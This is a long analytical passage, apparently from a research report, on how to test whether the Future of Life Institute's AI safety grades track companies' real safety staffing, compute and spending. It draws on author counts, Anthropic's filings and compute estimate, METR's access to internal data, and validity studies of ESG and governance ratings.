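Two of OpenAI's 2024 papers show how much an author count depends on the counting rules. Gao and colleagues' paper has nine authors. For *Deliberative Alignment*, Strauss and colleagues' bibliography lists the first ten authors, none of whom worked on the other paper, so the two papers give 19 names. Excluding Sutskever and Leike, who had left OpenAI by the time their paper appeared, reduces the count to 17. Also excluding Alec Radford and Jason Wei, who are much better known for making models more capable than for safety research, reduces it to 15.

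McAleese's estimate for all of OpenAI's technical safety staff in 2025 was also 15. These are only two papers, and FLI counts at least five more for that year, so a full author count would almost certainly be much higher than the staff estimate. This is partly because many authors of safety papers spend most of their time on other work.

Weighting researchers by their time on safety would help with this. If a quarter of someone's papers that year were about safety, the analyst could count them as a quarter of a person. Someone who left mid-year could count only for the months they worked. Sutskever and Leike each worked at OpenAI for about four and a half months of 2024, so together they would count as 0.75 of a full-time researcher if they spent all that time on safety. Both adjustments are approximate, but they would bring the result closer to the full-time equivalents that FLI asks companies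 to report.

Author lists also leave people out. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, names 29 people who work on safety at Google DeepMind. Three of them, Lewis Smith, Mary Phuong and Rory Greig, appear in the acknowledgments of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the company's long paper on its safety research, for commenting on a draft. An analyst using only that paper's author list would have missed all three. Using more papers reduces the problem. Phuong, for example, was the first author of a 2024 paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

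Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by taking two samples and counting how many individuals appear in both. In principle, the same method can estimate the size of a research team. Four of the first ten authors on Phuong's 2024 paper are also on the survey's list of 29. If both lists were random samples of the same team, the team would have about 73 people (29 × 10 / 4).

The real number was probably lower, since the company's researchers put the team at 30 to 50 people in August 2024. Some of the six unmatched authors may have come from other teams or left before the survey, which would inflate the estimate. With a full year of papers and a better staff list, the method could still give a useful estimate of how many people are missing.

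Paper counts also miss most pre-release safety testing, because companies publish it in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and both FLI and Strauss and colleagues exclude these. An employee who spends the whole year testing models for dangerous abilities may therefore never appear on a counted paper. Some of these documents have contributor sections that would identify such employees. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 credits people by area of work, so readers can pick out those who worked on safety. This is much more useful than an alphabetical list of several hundred names.

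No published study seems to have used author lists to count safety staff at these companies. Strauss and colleagues come closest, because they matched authors to employers, but they report counts of papers and citations rather than people. Their data would also need correcting. OpenAlex, the research database they used, had no papers from Anthropic, so they collected those from the company's website, but they did not do the same for Meta. They also appear to have missed the final version of one of OpenAI's most cited papers, on training models to follow instructions.

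Counting authors would be a better check on FLI's grades than counting papers, because reviewers see the number of papers on the grading sheets but not the number of authors. The author count would still depend partly on the paper count, since companies that publish more papers usually have more authors, and a company that stopped publishing would appear to have no safety staff.

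## Could compute, spending or legal filings serve as the yardstick?

Headcounts and author lists measure people, but safety researchers also need compute, because most of their experiments involve training or running AI models. Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers who share 2,000 chips. If it takes away 1,500 of the chips to train its next product, its safety headcount stays the same, but the researchers can run only about a quarter as many experiments. If instead ten of the researchers leave and the company triples the chips available to the other 40, its safety headcount falls by a fifth, but its research may well speed up.

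Compute also matters more as a measure now that AI models do some of the research. A company can have a hundred AI agents work on safety experiments without hiring anyone, and that work will show up only in its compute use.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

The best-known figure for safety compute is OpenAI's July 2023 promise to give its new Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said that "20% of compute is not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

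The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so it would be a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI added more. Josh You of Epoch AI writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate, 20 percent of the July 2023 amount would be less than 7 percent of the total a year later, and less than 1 percent after three years.

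The phrase "over the next four years" is ambiguous too. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of it in the fourth.

Kahn's article appeared in Fortune in May 2024, days after OpenAI disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it never got close to 20 percent of the July 2023 compute. The team's compute came from OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for more between those reviews, executives routinely refused. When Leike resigned, he wrote under his own name that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute."

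The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and lost his influence once Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If the five are right, OpenAI cut the team's resources months before the wave of resignations, and a headcount would not have shown the cut. A paper count would not have shown it either, because the team released a paper that December.

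OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work" and that they wanted to put more emphasis on testing models under development. Kahn's account of their reply includes no compute figure. OpenAI could have argued that compute for such testing, or for safety work by other teams, counted toward the pledge. Its 2023 announcement had said that it expected many teams to contribute.

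According to a later New Yorker report, summarized by Tech Brew, the team got only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. That probably breached the pledge in spirit, but it is also the share the team would have received under the version of the pledge that left most of the compute for the fourth year. OpenAI closed the team before the end of the first year, so nobody can check whether it would have provided the rest.

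To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much the team used, how to spread the 20 percent over four years, and whether other teams' work counted. The first two figures are in OpenAI's internal records. The other two questions depend on what OpenAI meant, which the team apparently didn't know.

The safety indices could not score the compute itself. A reviewer could have penalized OpenAI for breaking a promise without lowering its Existential Safety grade, because FLI's 2024 grading sheets also listed the end of the team under Governance. Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch had called the pledge smaller than people thought, and the wording of the pledge supports him.

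### Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent

Anthropic has since published an estimate of the compute it actually used for safety. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measurements to help the public follow AI development inside companies, including how they allocate compute, and gave Anthropic's own numbers. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development (R&D) compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

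Anthropic's figure is closer to a direct measure of how a company allocates compute to safety than anything in FLI's grading sheets. The July 2026 grades also could not have been based on it, because FLI stopped gathering evidence in June, three months before Anthropic published the figure. But one company's figure can't show whether companies with higher grades give safety more compute. The New Yorker's 1 to 2 percent for OpenAI isn't comparable, because it covers one team in an earlier period and appears to be a share of all compute, while Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of R&D compute only.

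A week is also a short period to measure. Suppose safety experiments use 6 units of compute and all other research uses 94. If the company then starts a large training run that doubles the compute for other research to 188 units, safety's share drops from 6 percent to 3.1 percent, even though the safety researchers have as much compute as before. An average over a year would be much more informative, and harder for a company to improve by picking a good week.

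Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities, training it to refuse harmful requests and monitoring agents could each take a lot of compute, and two companies could classify them differently.

### What financial filings disclose

Companies that sell shares to the public must publish audited accounts, and investors can sue over false statements in their filings. This makes the numbers more trustworthy than answers to FLI's survey, which FLI cannot verify. On 26 October, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public. By 17 November, it had filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

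The filing is quite informative about compute. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. The first amendment added third-quarter results, including revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

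Anthropic's S-1 does not appear to break out safety spending. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely, and his ten main takeaways cover cash, compute commitments and control of the company, but do not mention a safety budget. One of them is that Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A company has reason to downplay this to investors, who may see safety spending as money that could have gone into products, and to emphasize it when answering a survey for a safety scorecard. Any safety figure would therefore be more convincing if the company gave the same one to both audiences.

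Combining the filing with the 6 percent estimate gives a rough dollar amount. If two-thirds of the $8.9 billion went to R&D, then R&D took about $5.9 billion, and 6 percent of that is roughly $360 million in six months. For comparison, Anthropic spent $433 million on all its compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to You. The $360 million estimate assumes that one week in July was typical of the preceding half-year and that safety experiments used compute of average price, so the true amount could easily be half or double that.

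Even so, it suggests that a headcount leaves out a lot. Going by the profile counts, Anthropic has very roughly 100 safety staff, so the compute would come to around $7 million per person per year, probably more than most of them are paid.

Other companies' filings are less useful. US accounting rules require companies to report their total R&D cost, but not to break it down by purpose. Alphabet's total covers Search and phones as well as Google DeepMind, and Meta's includes virtual reality headsets. Alphabet spent about $49 billion on R&D in 2024. If Google DeepMind had 50 safety researchers who each cost $1 million a year, the team would account for about 0.1 percent of that spending, and doubling its size would not noticeably change the total.

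Z.ai, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, is a better case in principle because AI is its whole business. But its R&D total doesn't separate safety from other research. OpenAI has no public filing yet, and its listing is now expected next year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Its filing would let analysts compare R&D compute at two leading developers, though probably not safety compute.

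Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, could also carry safety figures. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The report assesses progress toward that purpose, starting with the technical problems of AI safety. Annual figures for safety headcount and safety's share of compute would fit there, and readers could follow them over time.

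### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and publish information about new models. It doesn't require them to disclose how many people, how much compute or how much money they devote to safety. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also centers on published frameworks and incident reports, and doesn't require developers to disclose a safety budget.

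SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A company that exaggerated its safety compute might break this rule. Companies can avoid that risk by publishing no figure, so the rule may make some of them more reluctant to volunteer one.

Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Auditors can ask for internal records, so this is the most promising of the three laws for measuring resource allocation. But if they mainly check whether companies follow their own frameworks, they will have reason to examine resources only where a framework promises them. Meta's framework promises resources to its Director of Alignment and Risk, so an auditor could reasonably ask to see the director's budget. The published result might still be only a statement that the resources were adequate, which would be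 hard to compare with another company's.

### METR's access to Anthropic's internal data

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has shown that an outside body can see a company's confidential figures without a law requiring it. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including figures on training compute and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

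The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's time. METR was studying the speed of research, which is a much harder question than how much staff and compute a company devotes to safety. Checking those would probably take less time, if the company kept usable records.

METR had access to non-public information, but Anthropic could redact any of it from publication and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgment of it.

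Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason applies less well to safety resources, because knowing how many people work on interpretability would hardly help a rival build a better model. Total research compute is more sensitive, but an evaluator could publish only the share that goes to safety, as Anthropic did in September.

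METR's work also shows why someone should check a company's own numbers. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read both the public report and a private version. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it misled readers about how close the company was to a factor of two. A company's claim about its safety compute could mislead in the same way.

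More checks of this kind may follow. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organizations to monitor measurements including compute allocation. It will keep the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Similar access at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be more useful for testing the grades than deeper access at Anthropic, because the test depends on comparing companies.

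### Comparing staff, compute and spending

| | Safety staff | Safety compute | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | High, but misses the resources each person has | High for experiments and AI agents, low for policy work | Covers both people and compute |
| Availability | Rough outside estimates for several companies | One company's estimate for one week | No total from any leading developer |
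| Ease of manipulation | Companies can relabel product staff | Companies can relabel tests or choose a favorable week | Companies can relabel costs and shift shared ones |
| Comparability | Fair, if everyone uses the same definition | Fair as a share, poor as a count of chips | Poor, because prices differ |

The price of compute varies too much between companies and over time for spending to serve as the yardstick, even though dollars can combine people, chips and grants in one total. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, and Rijo quotes the company as saying that this compute costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. If Anthropic moved its safety experiments onto short-term compute, its safety spending would rise even if it ran no more experiments. Google designs its own chips, so the same experiments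 may cost Google DeepMind less.

Some spending is also hard to classify. Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations. If some of those donations go to AI safety charities, an analyst could count them as support for outside research or exclude them as philanthropy. The amount in question could exceed everything the company spends on its own safety researchers.

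Compute shares avoid most of the price problem, but the type of chip still matters. If OpenAI did give the Superalignment team its oldest hardware, a share based on the number of chips would overstate the team's computing power. Companies would have to base the share on how much computing the chips could do.

For now, staff numbers are the most practical criterion because outsiders can estimate them without a company's permission, and FLI's survey already has a workable definition. The most valuable addition would be a yearly figure for safety's share of compute, because a company could keep every safety researcher and still cut their share from 6 percent to 2. Most of Kahn's sources described roughly this kind of cut at OpenAI.

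## What happened when company ratings in other fields were tested?

Investors have used ratings of companies' conduct since the 1980s. Most are now called ESG (environmental, social and governance) ratings. Some cover only governance, meaning how a company's board and shareholders keep its managers in check. Like AI safety grades, these ratings condense a lot of evidence into one score. But they cover thousands of companies, and regulators and courts keep records of much of what they should measure, so researchers have been able to test them properly. The ratings were fairly good at summarizing harm that regulators had already recorded, but poor at identifying well-managed companies.

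### Pollution ratings and measured pollution

KLD was a US rating firm whose data academics used more than any other firm's. It gave companies yes-or-no marks on seven environmental "concerns," such as substantial emissions, and seven "strengths," such as recycling. *How Well do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2008) compared these marks with the toxic emissions, regulatory penalties and major spills of 588 large US companies between 1991 and 2003.

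KLD recorded more concerns for companies that had polluted more, but it missed many of the worst cases. It flagged substantial emissions at only 53 percent of the companies in the top 3 percent for emissions relative to sales, and regulatory problems at 49 percent of those in the top 3 percent for penalties relative to sales. For the companies with the largest total emissions and penalties, the figures were 81 and 68 percent. KLD's analysts apparently noticed big polluters more readily than companies that polluted a lot for their size. Reviewers of AI companies could similarly notice a big safety team more readily than a large share of staff working on safety.

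Concerns also had some predictive value. Compared with similar companies, each additional concern was associated with nearly three times the emissions, 69 percent higher penalties and a 19 percent higher chance of a major spill, all in data released after the rating. Much of this association arose because companies that pollute one year usually pollute the next. After Chatterji and colleagues accounted for past performance, each additional concern was associated with 33 percent higher emissions and 50 percent higher penalties.

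The total number of strengths predicted none of these outcomes. This could be partly because the records covered only harms, so a strength for, say, a green product was unlikely to show up in them. But KLD also gave a strength specifically for "notably strong pollution prevention programs," which should show up in records of pollution, and the companies that had it did not pollute significantly less.

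Companies' past emissions, size and industry together explained 83.1 percent of the variation in their future emissions. Adding all 14 of KLD's marks raised this to 83.2 percent, so the rating added almost nothing to predictions based on that information.

All four indicators in FLI's Existential Safety grade are strengths in KLD's sense. Evidence of losses, such as departures, now goes mostly into the Governance sheet. If strengths are as uninformative about AI companies as they were about polluters, the resourcing grade depends on the less informative kind of evidence.

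A resourcing grade is easier to get right, though. KLD's strengths had to predict results, and a large pollution program can fail. A staffing grade only has to reflect how many people a company employs on safety, whether or not their research works. But it can't be checked against a record like the toxic releases that US law makes factories report, because no law makes AI developers report their safety staff.

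KLD's ratings also did better on other subjects. *Effectiveness of the KLD Social Ratings as a Measure of Workforce Diversity* reports that its diversity and governance ratings reflected past performance and predicted future performance. One possible reason is that outsiders can easily look up a company's executives and board members, but not who works on its safety team.

### Expert grades for corporate governance

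After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, firms that rate corporate governance advertised that they could spot the next such scandal. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) tested whether the ratings four of these firms gave at the end of 2005 predicted trouble. The sample of nearly 7,000 companies included 419 restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, and 191 class-action lawsuits.

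One of the four, The Corporate Library, worked much as FLI does. Its analysts relied on their own judgment rather than checklists and gave each company a grade from A to F. The firm said its ratings "have been proven to predict losses in shareholder value." Its grades had no significant association with restatements. Companies with worse grades faced more lawsuits, but this link disappeared once Daines and colleagues controlled for factors such as company size and share price swings. The firm's narrower score for accounting problems did predict restatements to some extent, so the overall grade seems to have hidden useful information, and FLI's single grade for a whole domain may do the same.

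The rating from GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) predicted restatements best, and the link was statistically significant. To see whether the rating was also useful, the researchers flagged every company with an estimated restatement risk above 10 percent, first using financial data alone and then adding the rating. Of the 1,489 companies in this test, 108 restated their accounts.

| Method | Companies flagged | Flagged and restated | Flagged but did not restate | Classified correctly |
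|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial data alone | 98 | 11 | 87 | 87.6% |
| Financial data and GMI rating | 240 | 28 | 212 | 80.4% |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 92.7% |

With the rating, the model identified 17 more of the companies that restated, but mostly by flagging far more companies. About 11 percent of the companies it flagged without the rating restated, compared with 12 percent of those it flagged with the rating. An investor who strongly wants to avoid restatements might still accept the extra false alarms. For most other purposes, a significant correlation was of very little use, and the same might be true of one between safety grades and headcounts.

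The published version of the study, *Rating the ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010), has a harsher conclusion than the working paper. Its results suggest that governance rankings do not give shareholders useful information.

*How Good Are Commercial Corporate Governance Ratings?*, a press summary from Stanford's business school, quotes Larcker on a more basic doubt about governance: "can you measure it without even talking to the companies being rated?" FLI does survey companies, but they have given hardly any numbers in answer to its question about safety headcount.

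The Future of Life Institute (FLI) bases its case for its grades largely on who gives them. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) describes the reviewers as "an independent panel of leading AI experts." Independence and expertise are good reasons to prefer these reviewers to a company's own staff, but they don't guarantee accuracy. Chatterji and colleagues point to more than 100 studies, in fields from college admissions to medical diagnosis, in which simple rules based on objective information nearly always beat expert judgment.

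This is probably the strongest general argument against FLI's free-form grading. It is weaker for resourcing, because a formula needs good inputs. FLI's most easily counted input is the number of safety papers, which rose at OpenAI as its safety staff shrank. A formula based on that number could easily do worse than a reviewer who had read the news.

The outcomes in the governance study have no good counterpart in AI. About 6 percent of the companies had a restatement. If AI developers had comparable safety failures at that rate, a panel grading nine companies would see about one every two editions on average, and it would take decades to learn whether the grades had predicted anything. Staffing is a more practical criterion because every company has some number of safety staff every year.

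### Agreement between raters

Researchers can also evaluate ratings by comparing them with each other, which requires no outcome data. The four governance ratings showed little agreement. GMI's ratings correlated at 0.48 with those of Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest rater, but the other five pairs had correlations between -0.01 and 0.08.

ESG raters agree somewhat more. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the 2014 scores that six raters gave the same 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The average correlation was highest for environmental scores, at 0.53, and lowest for governance scores, at 0.30. Credit ratings, by contrast, correlate at about 0.99.

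An average correlation of 0.54 between raters limits how accurate the typical rating can be. If all six raters were trying to measure the same quality and made independent errors of similar size, each rating would correlate with that quality at about 0.73, the square root of 0.54. The raters may share some errors, in which case that correlation would be lower.

The researchers then worked out where the disagreement came from. They sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use or product safety, and split the differences into three parts:

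- **Scope**, 38 percent: one rater covers a subject, such as lobbying, that another leaves out.
- **Measurement**, 56 percent: two raters cover the same subject but score the company differently on it.
- **Weight**, 6 percent: two raters give the same subject different importance in the total.

With another statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still mattered little.

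It is a little surprising that weights explain only a small share of the disagreement between ESG ratings, since readers often complain about hidden weights. If AI safety indices resemble ESG ratings, publishing the weights, as AI Lab Watch does, would resolve only a small part of any disagreement between indices. Most of the disagreement would come from what evidence the graders consider and how they interpret it.

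Raters disagreed even about plain facts. Membership in the UN Global Compact, a corporate responsibility pact, is public record, and the raters' scores for it correlated at 0.92. Their scores for whether the same person serves as chief executive and chair of the board correlated at only 0.59, though that is just as easy to check. Counting safety staff is much harder than checking either fact, so it is not very surprising that one outside estimate for OpenAI was 15 and another about 200.

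The July 2025 resourcing grades from FLI and AI Lab Watch correlate at 0.95 for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, so the two seem to agree far better than ESG raters do. But both scorecards use the same list of papers, and shared data makes raters agree. Berg and colleagues found this with KLD and the rating firm MSCI, which had bought KLD in 2010. Differences in measurement made up only 17 percent of the disagreement between their ratings.

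Five companies is also a very small sample. A correlation of 0.54 measured across 924 companies is uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction, but the same correlation measured across the nine companies that FLI now grades would be compatible with a true value anywhere from -0.19 to 0.89.

Part of the disagreement over measurement reflected a halo effect, in which a company that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with that rater in the others. This effect explained about 15 percent of the variation in category scores. One possible cause is that ESG analysts specialize in companies, so an analyst who admires a company may score it generously on everything. FLI's procedure may reduce the effect, because its reviewers compare all the companies on one domain before moving to the next. It can't remove the effect entirely, because a reviewer who thinks of Anthropic as the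 careful company will still think so when grading the next domain.

Unanswered questions are another possible cause. Some ESG raters never give a good score on an item the company left blank, whatever it does in practice, so a company that ignores questionnaires scores poorly in every category. FLI's reviewers similarly have to decide how to score xAI, which no longer answers the survey.

ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome, as *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, 2025) points out, so they may never converge. A credit rating predicts whether a borrower will default, and the outcome eventually becomes known. "AI safety" as a whole is more like ESG, since reasonable people can disagree about what belongs in it. Safety staffing is closer to credit, at least once the graders agree on who counts as safety staff.

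Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG ratings, though noisy, contain some real signal, especially about stock returns. They also oppose forcing all raters to use one standard, because companies would learn to manipulate it and nobody would have a reason to improve it. A single official definition of "safety researcher" would carry a similar risk.

### Scores changed after the fact

Suppose an index gives two companies a C this year. Two years later, one has doubled its safety team and the other has halved it. The publisher then revises its method and, knowing this, raises the first company's old grade to a B and lowers the second's to a D. In data downloaded after the revision, the grades will appear to have predicted which company would grow its team, although nobody could have predicted that from the grades as first published.

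Something similar may have happened with the data company Refinitiv's ESG scores. In *Is History Repeating Itself?*, Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) downloaded the scores for 2011 to 2017 in September 2018 and again, for the same companies, in September 2020. The median score was 18 percent lower in the second download, and the median environmental score was 44 percent lower. Only 70 percent of the top tenth was the same in both versions.

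In the original data, environmental and social scores had no relationship with a company's later stock returns. In the rewritten data, a company whose score was one standard deviation higher had later returns that were 0.94 percentage points higher per year. A strategy tested on the rewritten scores would therefore have shown a profit that no investor could have earned at the time. The rewriting also tended to give companies better environmental and social scores for years in which their shares had done well.

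Refinitiv announced a change of method in April 2020. It introduced weights for each industry and began scoring unreported yes-or-no items as zero instead of 0.5. But the researchers also found unannounced changes. Between two downloads six weeks apart in early 2021, 86 percent of the historical scores changed, although Refinitiv had altered the underlying data for only 6 percent of companies.

Berg, Fabisik and Sautner suspect a commercial motive, because investors prefer to buy ratings that seem to predict returns. Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?* reports that a Refinitiv spokesperson rejected the allegation of unannounced changes. Some of the small changes may be innocent. Refinitiv's scores are percentile ranks, so new data on one company can slightly shift the scores of others. This would not explain why the larger rewriting favored companies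 with good returns.

FLI's grades are less exposed to this problem because FLI publishes each edition as a separate report and doesn't sell them to investors. The evidence under the grades is less stable, since FLI revised its paper counts without explanation. AI Lab Watch is more exposed because its author can edit the website at any time. The criterion needs the same care. If an analyst estimates a company's 2025 headcount in 2027, after reading two more years of grades and news, the estimate may move closer to the grades.

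Changing Refinitiv's score for an unreported item from 0.5 to zero can lower a company's overall score even if its conduct stays the same. FLI has published no rule for scoring a missing headcount, so reviewers can each treat it differently and may change their approach next year.

### Reliability of an AI transparency index

Among indices of AI companies, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, has the best published evidence on reliability. It measures how much developers disclose about their models and how they build them. For the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), two researchers independently scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. They agreed on 85.2 percent of the 1,000 scores.

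Two people who guess on yes-or-no items will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 if scorers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Here it was 0.67, which is "substantial" agreement by a common rule of thumb and implies that chance alone would have produced about 55 percent agreement. The scorers still disagreed on an average of 15 items per company before they settled their differences and heard from the companies.

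The figure for FLI's reviewers would probably be lower, because a letter grade for Existential Safety requires them to weigh a company's research record against its missing strategy. That is a broader question than whether a company discloses the size of a model. Yes-or-no items make scorers more consistent, but they would also hide the difference between a safety team of five people and one of five hundred.

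The transparency index is also easier to validate, because it grades disclosure and anyone can check whether a company has disclosed something. It can't stand in for a resourcing grade, because a company can be transparent about having only two safety researchers.

Scores are hard to compare across editions of the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell by 17 points to 41 out of 100 in the latest edition. The team had made several indicators stricter and added new ones, so the average would have fallen somewhat even if the companies had disclosed as much as before. Such changes also affect some companies more than others. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025.

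The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. For six companies, the team gathered the evidence itself and used an AI agent to look for anything it had missed. Companies could also respond to their initial scores, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) attributes the vast majority of the score changes at that stage to information the companies provided. A company that takes part can therefore gain points without changing its practices. But a company can also rise in the ranking without submitting a report, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it moved from fifth to second among the six.

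## What would a criterion-validity test of these grades require?

Nobody seems to have published a criterion-validity test of an AI safety index. Searches turn up no study that compares an index's grades with companies' safety staff, compute or spending, though they do turn up audits of AI model benchmarks and figures on how often people who score companies agree with one another.

Researchers have got further with benchmarks because an auditor can run the same prompts repeatedly on many models. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that a model's score depends on how the tester runs the benchmark. The scores held up for concrete harms but failed substantially for categories that depend on values or context. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) asks whether HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, measures a single underlying tendency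 to refuse them. HarmBench is part of Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, which FLI uses in its Current Harms domain, so outsiders have audited a component of the FLI index, but in a domain that doesn't concern resources.

Among company indices, the AI Pluralism Index comes closest to providing a template. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which introduces the index, lists in advance the correlations that should appear if its scores are valid. For example, its transparency scores should agree with other measures of transparency, but "without complete overlap." For each release, two people separately score a sample of items, and the analysis checks whether the ranking holds up when the weights change. The index doesn't cover safety resources, but a test of FLI's grades could also set out its predictions before gathering data.

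### Fixing the quantity and the criterion

An analyst first has to choose the measure that the grade should agree with. The best main measure is probably the number of technical FTEs who work on extreme risks, counted on a fixed date under the definition in FLI's survey, because published research and support for outsiders, which seem to account for the top three companies' grades, should grow with the size of the team. A second analysis could use the share of technical staff who work on extreme risks, for readers who care about a company's priorities, but FLI would have to add a survey question on total technical staff.

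The analyst has to choose which comparison to test before seeing the data, because there are already at least 24 possible comparisons between FLI's grades and the published headcounts. If 24 comparisons were independent and no real relationship existed, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5 percent level would be 71 percent. These comparisons overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still far above 5 percent.

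Dividing two measures by the same total can also make them correlate when they are otherwise unrelated. Suppose an analyst divides both safety papers and safety staff by total employees. Both ratios will be high at small companies and low at large ones. If the three original numbers were unrelated and had the same standard deviation relative to their averages, the ratios would still correlate at about 0.5. The analyst should therefore express only the criterion as a share and leave the grade as it is.

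Companies could supply the staff numbers themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI is automating AI research, rates researcher headcount and the distribution of compute as relatively straightforward for companies to report. It also names both as feasible starting points for outside estimates. Companies would still need to split these figures into safety and other work. The written plan should specify how to count awkward cases, such as fellows on four-month placements, and how to treat a company that gives no figure.

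### Keeping the criterion from the graders

FLI sends the survey answers to the reviewers along with the grading sheets, so a clean test is impossible under the current procedure even if every company answers the staffing question. Companies would have to give their headcounts to someone other than FLI, who would withhold them from the reviewers until they had submitted their grades.

FLI would be withholding useful evidence, since a reviewer who knows that a company has 12 safety researchers can grade it better than one who has to guess. The test would also work only once for each set of figures, because the next panel would know the headcounts after they were published. The following test would need new figures, and a panel that remembers the old ones would probably guess most of the new ones correctly.

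External auditors might have the figures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor with access to payroll and team lists could count safety staff by a common definition and release the numbers on an agreed date. It is unclear whether the auditors will look at staffing.

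FLI should probably not run the test alone. It has an interest in the result and, as Axios notes, has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. An outside statistician could collect the sealed headcounts from the companies and the sealed grades from FLI.

### A separate grade from each reviewer

The Existential Safety grade combines resources with strategy, so the test also needs a grade for resources alone. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) form has one row for grades and an optional box where reviewers can note how they weighted the indicators. FLI could add a second row for grading how much each company puts into research on extreme risks, from A for the most to F for almost nothing. Reviewers should fill it in after the domain grade, so that it can't influence the grade FLI publishes.

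Comparing both grades with the headcounts would show why a grade fails to track staffing. If only the new grade tracks staffing, the reviewers can infer how much companies invest in safety but give it little weight in the Existential Safety grade. If neither grade does, the sheets probably contain too little evidence for reviewers to infer investment.

FLI would also need to release every reviewer's grades, which it could do under labels such as "Reviewer 4." Reviewers should grade without conferring, and each should grade all the companies. Otherwise a company could get a higher average just because a lenient reviewer graded it.

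### How unreliable measures hide a relationship

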